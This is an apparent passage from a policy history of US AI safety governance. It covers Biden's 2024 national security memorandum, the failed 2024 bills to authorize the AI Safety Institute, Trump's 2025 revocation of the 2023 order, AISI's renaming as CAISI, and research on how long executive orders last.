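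### The national security memorandum of October 2024

In the 2023 order, Biden asked his staff to draft a memorandum on AI and national security within 270 days, covering military and intelligence uses as well as threats from adversaries. He signed it on 24 October 2024. A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to agencies, and like an executive order it lasts only until a president replaces or withdraws it.

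Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact for developers who wanted their models tested. He told it to try to test at least two frontier models by 22 April 2025, before their release, and to report its findings to him every year. Its tests could cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and how far a system could act autonomously.

The memorandum assigned classified testing to agencies that already handled secret information. The NSA had to build the capacity to test models for offensive cyber abilities, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI shared the classified work on chemical and biological threats.

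The president had now assigned tasks directly to AISI, which the 2023 order had not done. AISI gained no power over companies, since all testing remained voluntary.

### How the order divided the work

The Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 actions in the 2023 order, assigned to more than 50 federal entities. Researchers at Stanford split the text more finely and counted 150 requirements. Many were unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as those on visas for AI experts and job descriptions for data scientists. The table shows the main tasks that addressed it.

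| Task | Who was responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and cluster owners | Commerce | 90 days |
| Guidelines for red-team testing | Commerce, through NIST | 270 days |
| Tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats | Energy | 270 days |
| Report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction | Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Contract for a study of AI and biosecurity | Defense | 120 days |
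| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | OSTP | 180 days |
| Assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Agencies responsible for each sector, reporting to Homeland Security | 90 days, then yearly |
| Report on models with openly available weights | Commerce, through its telecommunications office | 270 days |
| Draft of the national security memorandum | National security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy | 270 days |

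Independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were outside the order's definition of an agency. Biden could only encourage them to take part.

The division of work among agencies followed their expertise. For example, the Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and Homeland Security already coordinated the protection of power grids and water systems. The White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on time.

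Loss of control was the least covered risk. It appeared in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and developers had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. But Biden assigned no agency specifically to study it until the memorandum a year later, when he gave AISI the job of testing models for autonomy.

Biden set up a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies and make sure they carried out AI policy on time. He gave it no particular responsibility for catastrophic risk. Its chair, deputy chief of staff for policy Bruce Reed, also oversaw much of the president's other domestic policy. The order named 28 other members, including the secretaries of agriculture, education and veterans affairs and the head of the Small Business Administration, but not the directors of NIST or the NSA.

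No one below the president was in charge of catastrophic risk. Responsibility was split among many offices, as it had been under Trump's orders.

If a developer had reported to BIS in late 2024 that its new model gave real help in making a dangerous pathogen, BIS would have held the test results, NIST would have written the testing guidance, and the Department of Energy would have had tools to check the finding. Homeland Security had already sent the president its report on such risks, and OSTP had written the rules for screening DNA orders. But the order gave none of these agencies the power to stop the release, and Biden had not said which official should decide what to do next.

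## 2024: the bills to put the AI Safety Institute into law

AISI had no statute of its own in 2024, so a later Commerce Secretary could close it without asking Congress. Two bills in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) would have written it into law. Both cleared committee with bipartisan support, but neither reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

### The Senate bill

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024. Three more Republicans eventually cosponsored it: Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

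The committee replaced the text in July. Under the new version NIST would have had 90 days to establish AISI by law, with the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. AISI's functions included:

- assessing AI systems, using information that was public or that companies had volunteered
- supporting red-team tests, and building test environments with allied countries
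- publishing tools to protect the systems on which developers train their models
- finding ways to detect and label AI-generated content
- cataloguing existing tests of AI systems and checking whether they worked

The stronger April text would have had AISI run regular evaluations of what models could do, write guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm, and answer to a director appointed by the head of NIST. The committee's version left out all three. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, objected in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) that the bill no longer designated anyone to lead AISI. It also wanted AISI to test models itself, whereas the bill mostly had it "supporting" and "coordinating" the work of others.

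The committee put the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk in a separate programme, which NIST and the Energy Department would have run jointly. The bill required them to give priority to autonomous hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using classified laboratories if necessary. Developers could have volunteered their models for testing. The Future of Life Institute would have preferred to have a single office in charge. NIST would also normally have had to pay to use the Energy Department's computers and laboratories, and the bill authorized no money for that.

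### The House bill

In the House, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Frank Lucas and Democrats Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) on 9 September. Obernolte and Lieu led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, and Lucas and Lofgren were the senior members of its science committee.

Their bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST, run by the head of NIST or a deputy. The centre would have had to support research on AI risks and assess how someone could use AI to threaten economic or national security. The bill also allowed, but did not require, it to evaluate AI systems and research how to measure their safety. The bill did not mention AISI, but Commerce would presumably have turned AISI into the new centre, since the two had nearly the same job.

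The bills differed more on money and duration:

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorized | None for AISI | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Sunset clause | None for AISI; the testing programme ends after seven years | The whole centre ends after six years |
| Experts NIST may hire outside the normal rules | 30 instead of 15, until the end of 2035 | 15, until 2029 instead of 2027 |
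| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Information that companies share | Only AISI and the company may see confidential material | No government agency may use it to regulate the company |

The House bill's $10 million matched the most that Congress had set aside for AISI in the 2024 budget. The bill required NIST to establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the centre would have depended on Congress appropriating the money.

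The hiring figures apply to experts whom NIST can hire outside the usual process, and AISI could have recruited other staff in the ordinary way. The Future of Life Institute probably misread the figures when it treated them as limits on staff and called 30 people "extremely restrictive".

Neither bill would have required developers to hand over a model, report a training run or delay a release, and both ruled out new enforcement powers for NIST. Cantwell told her committee that the Senate bill did not include "any new requirement on companies" (recording on Dailymotion). The duty to report to Commerce would still have come only from the 2023 order.

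### What the government could do with a bad test result

Suppose a developer gave AISI confidential test results suggesting that its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Under the Senate bill, AISI could have shared only "aggregated, deidentified information" with Homeland Security or the Energy Department, not the results themselves. The Future of Life Institute proposed an exception for national security, but the Senate committee's final text did not include one.

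Under the House bill, other agencies could have seen the results, but no federal, state, local or tribal agency could have used them to regulate that developer. The Future of Life Institute called this ban "highly risky" because it would apply even if the information revealed an urgent danger.

There is a good argument for some protection of this kind, since companies did not have to share anything with AISI and would share less if it might pass the information to a regulator. The House clause went further than that argument requires because it had no exception for emergencies. But it left existing reporting rules alone, so BIS could still have demanded the same information under the Defense Production Act.

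### Through committee

The Senate committee planned to take up Cantwell and Young's bill in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The committee took up the bill on 31 July, just before the August recess.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) describes one, which had no cosponsors, that would have replaced the whole bill. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in the 2023 order and in the AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles the White House published in 2022. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

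Cruz lost several votes at the meeting. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that the committee voted 14 to 12 against his amendment to rescind the 2023 order. The vote followed party lines, so Republican cosponsors of the AISI bill voted to end the order. They evidently did not think that supporting the bill meant supporting the order.

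Another of his amendments would have required both chambers to approve international agreements on AI. It failed too, and Young was the only Republican to vote against it.

But the committee accepted two of Cruz's amendments. One, which Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) calls the "no woke AI" amendment, required the president to ban, within seven days of enactment, any agency policy that encouraged certain ideas. Most of these were about race and sex, but the list included the idea that AI systems should be designed to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. Biden had told agencies in the 2023 order to guard against discrimination by AI, so signing the bill would have committed him to undoing some of his own policy.

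The other amendment targeted people paid by outside organizations to work in government. Nextgov described it as a ban on consultants linked to large technology companies, but the final text only required outside fellows and contractors to certify that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions". It also required inspectors general to audit the use of these workers every year.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote (*Executive Session*, 2024), which leaves no list of who was for and against. On the same day, the committee passed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power, by 19 votes to 7.

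The House moved faster. Its science committee approved H.R. 9497, with amendments, by voice vote on 11 September, two days after its introduction.

### Who wanted the bills passed

Large AI companies supported both bills. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate version in the week of the July vote, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Scale AI among the House bill's endorsers, along with two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy.

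In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked congressional leaders in a letter to authorize AISI before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The signatories argued that other countries were establishing safety institutes and that NIST's work was essential to American leadership in AI and to national security.

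Many supporters also feared that a new president would close the institute. In July, the Republican Party had adopted a platform that promised to repeal the 2023 order. After the committee vote, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote that AISI's existence beyond 2024 was in doubt without action by Congress. MeriTalk wrongly wrote as if the order had created the institute. Revoking the order would not have closed AISI, but a new Commerce Secretary could have. Obernolte was still making a similar argument in 2026, when he said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

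The companies had an obvious reason to like the bills, which would give them a government partner without a regulator's powers. The Center for AI Policy supported the House bill for nearly the opposite reason. *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* argued that companies training billion-dollar models should have to use safety benchmarks, and that better benchmarks would "remove a common objection to mandatory safety audits". This disagreement did not matter while everyone was only asking for an institute, but it gave opponents some grounds for thinking the institute was a first step toward regulation.

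### What Cruz and other Republicans objected to

Cruz mainly objected that the bill would make Biden's policy permanent. He said it took the powers Biden had given NIST and wrote into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and by people from large technology companies. He also objected to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental damage and bias among the risks.

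In his opening remarks he also called the existential risks of AI "all theoretical" and said nobody had ever seen such damage. He accused "well-connected AI entrepreneurs" of exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to win government protection. A senior Republican aide made the same argument to Axios before the vote, pointing to officials who had worked for technology companies.

Cruz's third worry was foreign influence. He said the administration had given "zero" specifics about an AI agreement with Britain that Vice President Harris had promoted. He expected officials to use such agreements to "backdoor" European rules into American policy. Cantwell replied that the agreements were not binding and were a way to promote American interests abroad.

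Cruz also warned that regulation would help China, and asked Congress to keep AI legislation "incremental and targeted". The AISI bill was modest by that standard, since it gave NIST no power to make rules and any European-style regulation would have needed a separate law. His concern about company influence was better founded, because AISI relied on developers to give it access to the models it tested. A statute giving AISI the power to demand access would have reduced that reliance, but Cruz would have opposed it.

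### Why neither bill passed

Lawyers following the bills did not expect a separate vote on them. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) predicted in August that the Senate would not have time for one, and that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to year-end legislation that had to pass. DLA Piper suggested the annual defence bill, which Congress had used for AI statutes in 2020 and 2022.

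The sponsors needed the defence bill because time was short, but that does not explain why they failed to get AISI into it, since Congress did pass a defence bill that December. The Senate voted for it on the 18th, the same day Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full chamber. LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) shows that the Congressional Budget Office also sent the House its cost estimate for H.R. 9497 that day. By then it was too late to pass either AISI bill through the ordinary process.

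Axios's *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, about Cantwell and Young's second attempt in 2026, gives the most direct explanation. It attributes the failure to "pushback from a few Senate Republicans", including Cruz. The explanation is one sentence written more than a year later and doesn't specify what the senators demanded, but it fits with what Cruz said and did in July.

It also fits with how Congress puts the defence bill together. The negotiators usually include a provision from another committee's area only if that committee's leaders in both parties agree. As the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, Cruz could therefore probably keep AISI out even though most of his committee had no recorded objection. The AISI provision did not get in even though Wicker, a cosponsor of the Senate bill, was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee and one of the defence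 bill's main negotiators.

Both bills provided for a voluntary testing body at NIST, which was the main point. Disputes over other provisions may have made agreement harder. The two chambers had different names for the institute and different sunset clauses, and many Democrats would have disliked Cruz's ban on equity policies. But negotiators settle bigger differences than these every year, and there is no public evidence that the talks broke down over any of them.

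The election probably made Cruz less willing to compromise. Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November, so he could expect to chair the Commerce Committee from January, under a president who had promised to repeal the 2023 order. If he waited a few weeks, he could write his own bill or none. But he had opposed the Senate bill since at least July, so the election can't be why he first opposed it.

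The best-supported explanation for the measure's failure is that a small group of senators in a position to block it opposed it, helped by a crowded calendar and then by the election result. It is less clear how far they opposed the idea of a federal testing body. Cruz attacked the institute itself, but mostly as part of Biden's programme. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee in 2026 that a law for the renamed body was an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda, according to MeriTalk. That suggests many Republicans objected more to the institute's link to Biden and its focus on safety than to the government testing AI models.

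### AISI on 19 January 2025

On the last full day of Biden's presidency, AISI was funded by a stopgap law that continued the previous year's funding until 14 March, because Congress had not finished the 2025 budget. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force, as was Biden's national security memorandum, and its parent agency had broad legal powers.

NIST's statute, as Congress amended it in 2020, already covered research on the safety and reliability of AI. AISI could work under that law, and NIST would keep those responsibilities whatever happened to the institute. But no law established AISI itself, so the next Commerce Secretary could rename it, change its mission, move its staff to other work or shut it down.

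## January to June 2025: what the revocation ended and what outlasted it

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration. Agencies had been acting on it for almost 15 months by then, and much of what they had set up could continue without it. Over the next five months his administration let the reporting duty on AI developers lapse, but it kept most of Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, as well as the government's testing body, which it renamed.

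### One entry in a list of 78

Executive Order 14148 revoked 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. The 2023 order is the 59th entry in the list, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump explained all the revocations in one short section about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and did not mention AI.

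Trump included the 2023 order among his revocations because the Republican platform had promised during the campaign to repeal it. CPO Magazine wrote that the public had probably not noticed the promise among so many other issues.

Trump also ordered two reviews. The directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council had to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind, so the October 2024 memorandum on AI came under review.

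The agencies' work remained in effect until someone acted on these reviews. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that Trump had cancelled Biden's order but not the actions agencies had taken under it.

### Order 14179

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which was entirely about AI. The text in the Federal Register (2025) sets out a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" and gives officials three tasks:

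- Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan for achieving that policy.
- The same three advisers had to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that was, or might be, an obstacle to the policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that took time, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.
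- OMB had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it.

Trump wrote in the order's introduction that he was revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", but none of its provisions does so. He had already revoked the 2023 order, and he left everything else to the review. He did not mention AISI or BIS's proposed reporting rule in the order.

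On Monday Trump had asked the two policy directors to review actions under the 2023 order, and on Thursday he gave the same job to his science, AI and national security advisers. The White House does not appear to have published the results of either review, so their decisions can only be inferred from what agencies did next.

### How little the law required

Trump did not have to give reasons for revoking Biden's order or invite public comment. The Defense Production Act allows a president to collect information from companies but does not require it, so he violated no statutory duty by stopping. The order also had the usual clause saying it created no enforceable rights, so anyone who wanted the reports to continue had no grounds to sue.

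The Trump administration had to tell Congress about one part of the change. Biden had used emergency powers for his planned rule on cloud companies with foreign customers, and the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act require presidents to keep Congress informed about such powers.

On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after revoking the 2023 order, Trump reported the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House. He wrote that the order had amended President Obama's 2015 order declaring an emergency over malicious cyber activity, and that the emergency "remains in effect". The House referred the letter to its Foreign Affairs Committee, but Congress did not have to approve anything.

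Trump had good reason to keep the emergency, since it is the basis for sanctions on foreign hackers. Because the emergency remains in place, he or a later president could still use emergency powers to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce still has its draft rule from January 2024, but Trump revoked the 2023 order that told it to finish the rule.

### What happened to each item

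The table tracks ten products of Biden's AI policy. Congress had required only two by statute, OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI and the public lists of those uses.

| Item | Legal footing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to Commerce | 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended with the order |
| BIS rule on quarterly reports | None yet, as it was only a proposal | BIS has not issued a final rule |
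| AISI | Decision by the Commerce Secretary, under NIST's general powers | Became CAISI in June 2025 |
| AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary | Both companies kept working with CAISI |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Presidential directive | Stayed in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
| OMB's rules on agencies' use of AI | A 2020 statute required guidance; the 2023 order shaped its content | OMB replaced them in April 2025 and kept most of the safeguards |
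| Chief AI officers | 2023 order and OMB's rules | OMB kept them |
| Public lists of AI uses | A 2022 statute and Trump's own 2020 order | Continued |
| Pilot National AI Research Resource | 2023 order and the National Science Foundation's general powers | Continued |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | 2023 order, through conditions on research grants | Trump ordered a new version in May 2025, and none had clearly appeared by July 2026 |

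### Did any developer go on reporting?

Biden had told the Commerce Secretary to require companies to report, rather than ordering them to do so himself, and Trump cancelled that instruction. BIS had sent its only known survey a year earlier, and its rule for quarterly reports was still a proposal. So BIS had no regulation to repeal, and probably no company had a report due in January 2025.

BIS could have sent developers a second survey in the spring of 2025 without the 2023 order or any new instruction from the president. In its proposed rule, it cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 Obama order delegating powers under the Act, and the 2023 order. Trump left the 2012 order in place, and the Act did not expire until the end of September 2025. BIS had also planned to collect the reports under a general survey programme already cleared under federal paperwork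 law.

BIS has not announced another survey, and no developer has said that it went on reporting. Companies' answers are confidential, so a second survey could have gone unnoticed. But it is hard to see why officials would have sent one when the president had just cancelled the policy behind it, and companies had little reason to report voluntarily.

Some developers kept sharing their models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described continuing joint tests with CAISI. Those tests could show officials how particular models behaved, but they could not replace the reports. The reports would also have covered companies without an agreement, and would have shown who was planning a large training run and how well each company protected its model weights.

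### The rules for agencies' own use of AI

OMB replaced the two memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. The safeguards changed little, although the White House presented the new policy as a break with Biden's. Biden's OMB had divided sensitive uses of AI into those affecting people's rights and those affecting their safety. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) combines them into one category of "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a main basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

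Agencies still have to test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its likely effects in writing, and monitor its performance. They must stop using a system that does not meet the requirements. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change", although it also listed some differences:

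- Agencies had more time to comply. Biden's deadline had been 1 December 2024, and the new one was a year after the memorandum came out.
- Two items disappeared from the list of sensitive uses: AI in election infrastructure, and AI that copies a person's likeness without consent.
- AI suppliers could no longer train their commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency explicitly agreed.

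The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB a reason to replace the rules instead of just cancelling them, and OMB acknowledged that the Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". OMB also used the definition of an agency in the 2020 and 2022 acts, which covered the independent regulators that Trump's 2020 order had left out. But the Act probably did not force OMB to replace the rules. Biden's officials had missed its deadline by more than two years without penalty, and Trump's could have delayed as well.

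No statute required agencies to have chief AI officers. Biden had created the position in his 2023 order, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024. In 2025, OMB told every agency to keep its officer or name one within 60 days, citing two of Trump's orders, neither of which had created the position. OMB also kept the officers' council, which was set to expire in five years. FedScoop reported that the administration had retained both from Biden.

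OMB cited the 2022 statute as authority for the public lists of AI uses. Unless Congress renews the statute's five-year requirement, the lists will depend on Trump's 2020 order and OMB's own instructions once that requirement lapses.

The pilot National AI Research Resource also continued. The National Science Foundation uses it to give researchers access to computing power, data and AI models contributed by agencies and companies. Biden had ordered the pilot in 2023, but the foundation has broad statutory power to support research and did not need his order to keep it going. The administration's July 2025 action plan proposed building on the pilot. The CREATE AI Act, which would have made the resource permanent, had not passed.

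None of this did much about catastrophic risk. The memorandum covers AI that agencies use themselves, and OMB expressly left out rules for private companies.

### The memorandum Trump left in place

*The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) noted shortly before the inauguration that Trump could rescind Biden's national security memorandum on AI on his first day, but he did not. On 14 March 2025, eight days after the national security adviser's recommendations were due, he revoked 18 more of Biden's actions. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* lists two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales, and several decisions under the Defense Production Act on goods such as solar panels, insulation and infant formula. It does not list the AI memorandum.

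Biden's memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026, the replacement date given in the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump rescinded it in one line of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it "outdated" and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single suppliers.

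The White House tolerated those problems for more than 16 months, which is odd if they were serious. The most likely explanation is that the memorandum was not a priority. Much of it was about getting the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which Trump also wanted. GZERO Media (2024) described it as Biden's case for cooperation between the military and industry.

So AISI formally kept the testing tasks Biden had given it, but officials may no longer have treated them as instructions. Commerce did not mention Biden's memorandum when it reorganized the institute that June. Trump's new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, as Biden's was, and its public text gives CAISI no role.

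### AISI becomes CAISI

AISI's future was unclear for most of the spring. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and neither of Trump's January orders mentioned the institute. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

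The work changed less than that sentence suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST and remained the main point of contact for AI companies. It would still write voluntary guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test their models for national security risks. Lutnick made three main changes to the mission.

He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These risks overlap with those AISI had tested for in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The list omits loss of control, although Biden's memorandum, then still in force, let the institute test how far a system could act autonomously. "Such as" leaves room for those tests, but a director who wanted to run them would have to argue that loss of control was a demonstrable risk, which Senator Ted Cruz and other critics of AISI denied.

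Lutnick also told CAISI to compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, track how widely foreign systems were being adopted, and look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in them.

CAISI, AISI's successor, would represent the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A year earlier, Cruz had opposed AISI partly because he feared it would bring European rules to America.

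Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Paulo Carvao, in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, called it "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organized the 2024 letter asking Congress to authorize AISI, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" was continuing.

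MacKenzie is closer to the truth about the testing, since CAISI kept the tools and most of the subjects. Carvao (2025) has a point about the institute's purpose, because a body that has to promote American AI abroad and also judge whether American models are dangerous has a reason to play down bad results.

The institute probably survived without a statute for several reasons. NIST already had the legal power to do this kind of research, so Lutnick could continue it without permission from Congress. Money was also available, because in March 2025 Congress had extended the previous year's funding to the end of September. MacKenzie credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. The largest AI companies had indeed lobbied for the institute, though his group had an interest in saying that its campaign had worked.

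Lutnick did not explain why he kept AISI, but its new mission suggests that the administration also wanted it to test Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, and R1 performed close to the best American models. Officials who worried about Chinese AI would have needed someone who could test it, and AISI had the staff.

When Trump signed the 2026 order a year later, Senator Mark Warner said the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", as Fortune (2026) reported. His criticism is fair about the reporting duty but less fair about testing, which the government had never stopped.

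### Legal footing or the administration's wishes?

Two explanations fit the survival of the lists of AI uses and the end of the developers' reports equally well. One is that legal footing decided the outcome, so items backed by a statute lasted and the rest ended. The other is that the administration kept what it liked. The lists had begun with Trump's own order in 2020, and his party had campaigned against the order that required the reports.

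The cases where legal footing and the administration's wishes would lead to different outcomes favour the administration's wishes as the explanation for what outlasted the revocation. AISI, its company agreements and the chief AI officers had no statute of their own, so on legal footing alone they were as exposed as the reporting duty. The administration could have ended any of them within days, but it kept all three. By contrast, BIS still had the legal power to demand the reports and did not use it.

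In January 2025, AI companies had no statutory duty that the new administration opposed, which would have been the best test. The closest substitute is the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that BIS published five days before Biden left office. It expanded licensing requirements for exports of advanced AI chips and added controls on exporting the weights of some AI models, with compliance due from 15 May 2025. The rule rested on export-control law and not on the 2023 order, so the revocation did not affect it.

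In May, before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. The bureau said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as "second-tier". An announcement could not repeal a published regulation, and BIS said it would publish another regulation to do so. In the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court has held since 1985 that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

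Ten months after the announcement, BIS still had not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to OMB for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later. The post could not explain the withdrawal.

In the summer of 2025, the rule had as little effect on chip exporters as the cancelled reporting duty had on developers. A later administration could in principle start enforcing the rule again, but BIS would have to write a reporting rule from its old draft. The rule's firmer legal footing made it harder to erase but did not make the government enforce it.

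Neither explanation accounts for the survival of synthetic DNA screening. In April 2024, Biden's science office had published a framework requiring researchers with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel the framework. On 5 May 2025 he signed an order on the safety of biological research, directing the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He asked for comprehensive and verifiable screening, so he evidently wanted to keep some version of it.

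The deadline for the new framework passed on 3 August 2025. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the federal health preparedness office, ASPR, continued to promise an update "once the new framework is available". Legis1 (2026) reported that as of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the science office had completed it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a paper listed by the research organization RAND, treats the 2024 requirements as countermanded and what comes next as uncertain.

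A policy that the president supported had therefore stalled, apparently because nobody made sure officials finished the replacement. Some suppliers still screen orders voluntarily under an industry protocol. In June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. GEN (2026) described the proposal as a rare point of agreement between the heads of the major AI companies and their critics.

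## How long executive orders, agencies and statutes last

The AI measures of 2025 cannot show how much legal form matters, because there are too few of them and the administration liked nearly all of those that survived. Political scientists have studied the question using thousands of executive orders, several hundred agencies and about two thousand federal programmes. On average, agencies created by statute last longer than those created by executive action. That average is a weaker guide to what happens when a president is determined to close a statutory agency, as Trump has been with several since 2025.

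### How researchers measure survival

Many of the orders and agencies in any sample still exist when the study ends, and leaving them out would make the average lifespan too short. Survival analysis avoids this by calculating the hazard rate, which is the share of agencies existing at the start of a year that end during it. An agency that still exists counts for every year from its creation until the study ends.

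The hazard rate gives the chance of survival over any period. If 5 percent of the remaining agencies end each year, 95 percent survive the first year, 95 percent of those survive the second, and after four years 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, are left.

Researchers often use the Cox model to compare types of agency or order. It estimates how much a feature, such as a hostile president, multiplies the hazard rate, without assuming how the rate changes with age.

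### How often presidents revoke orders

The main study of executive orders is political scientist Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017). It applies a Cox model to orders from 1937 to 2013, with one observation for each year an order was in force. Thrower found that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with, and that orders signed during conflict between the president and Congress last longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes the longer duration to "higher quality and consensus".

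By that reasoning, the 2023 order should have been fairly durable, because Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, but this part of Thrower's result is shaky. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rebuilt her data and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders recorded as revoked by the wrong president. Correcting these errors changed the results little, but by adding or dropping control variables, they could make the effect of most factors positive, negative or negligible. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most consistent.

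Lowande and Poznansky then used a simpler measure, whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. Presidents revoked about 11 percent of orders in that time. The risk was higher for an order like Biden's, which needed continuing enforcement and passed from a president facing a divided Congress to an opponent whose party held both chambers. Adding the coefficients for those conditions in their simplest model gives a 20 percent chance of revocation within a term.

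Most orders survive because nobody has a reason to revoke them. *Between Two Fires*, an undated manuscript, reports that presidents had revoked 31 percent of the orders signed between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21 percent. Many revocations only clear out old orders. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and his White House described them as "obsolete or inactive".

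### Was January 2025 typical?

In early 2025, Trump revoked an unusually large number of recent orders unusually quickly. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* reports that Biden revoked 42 of Trump's orders in his first 100 days, then a record, and that Trump revoked 91 of Biden's in January and February 2025.

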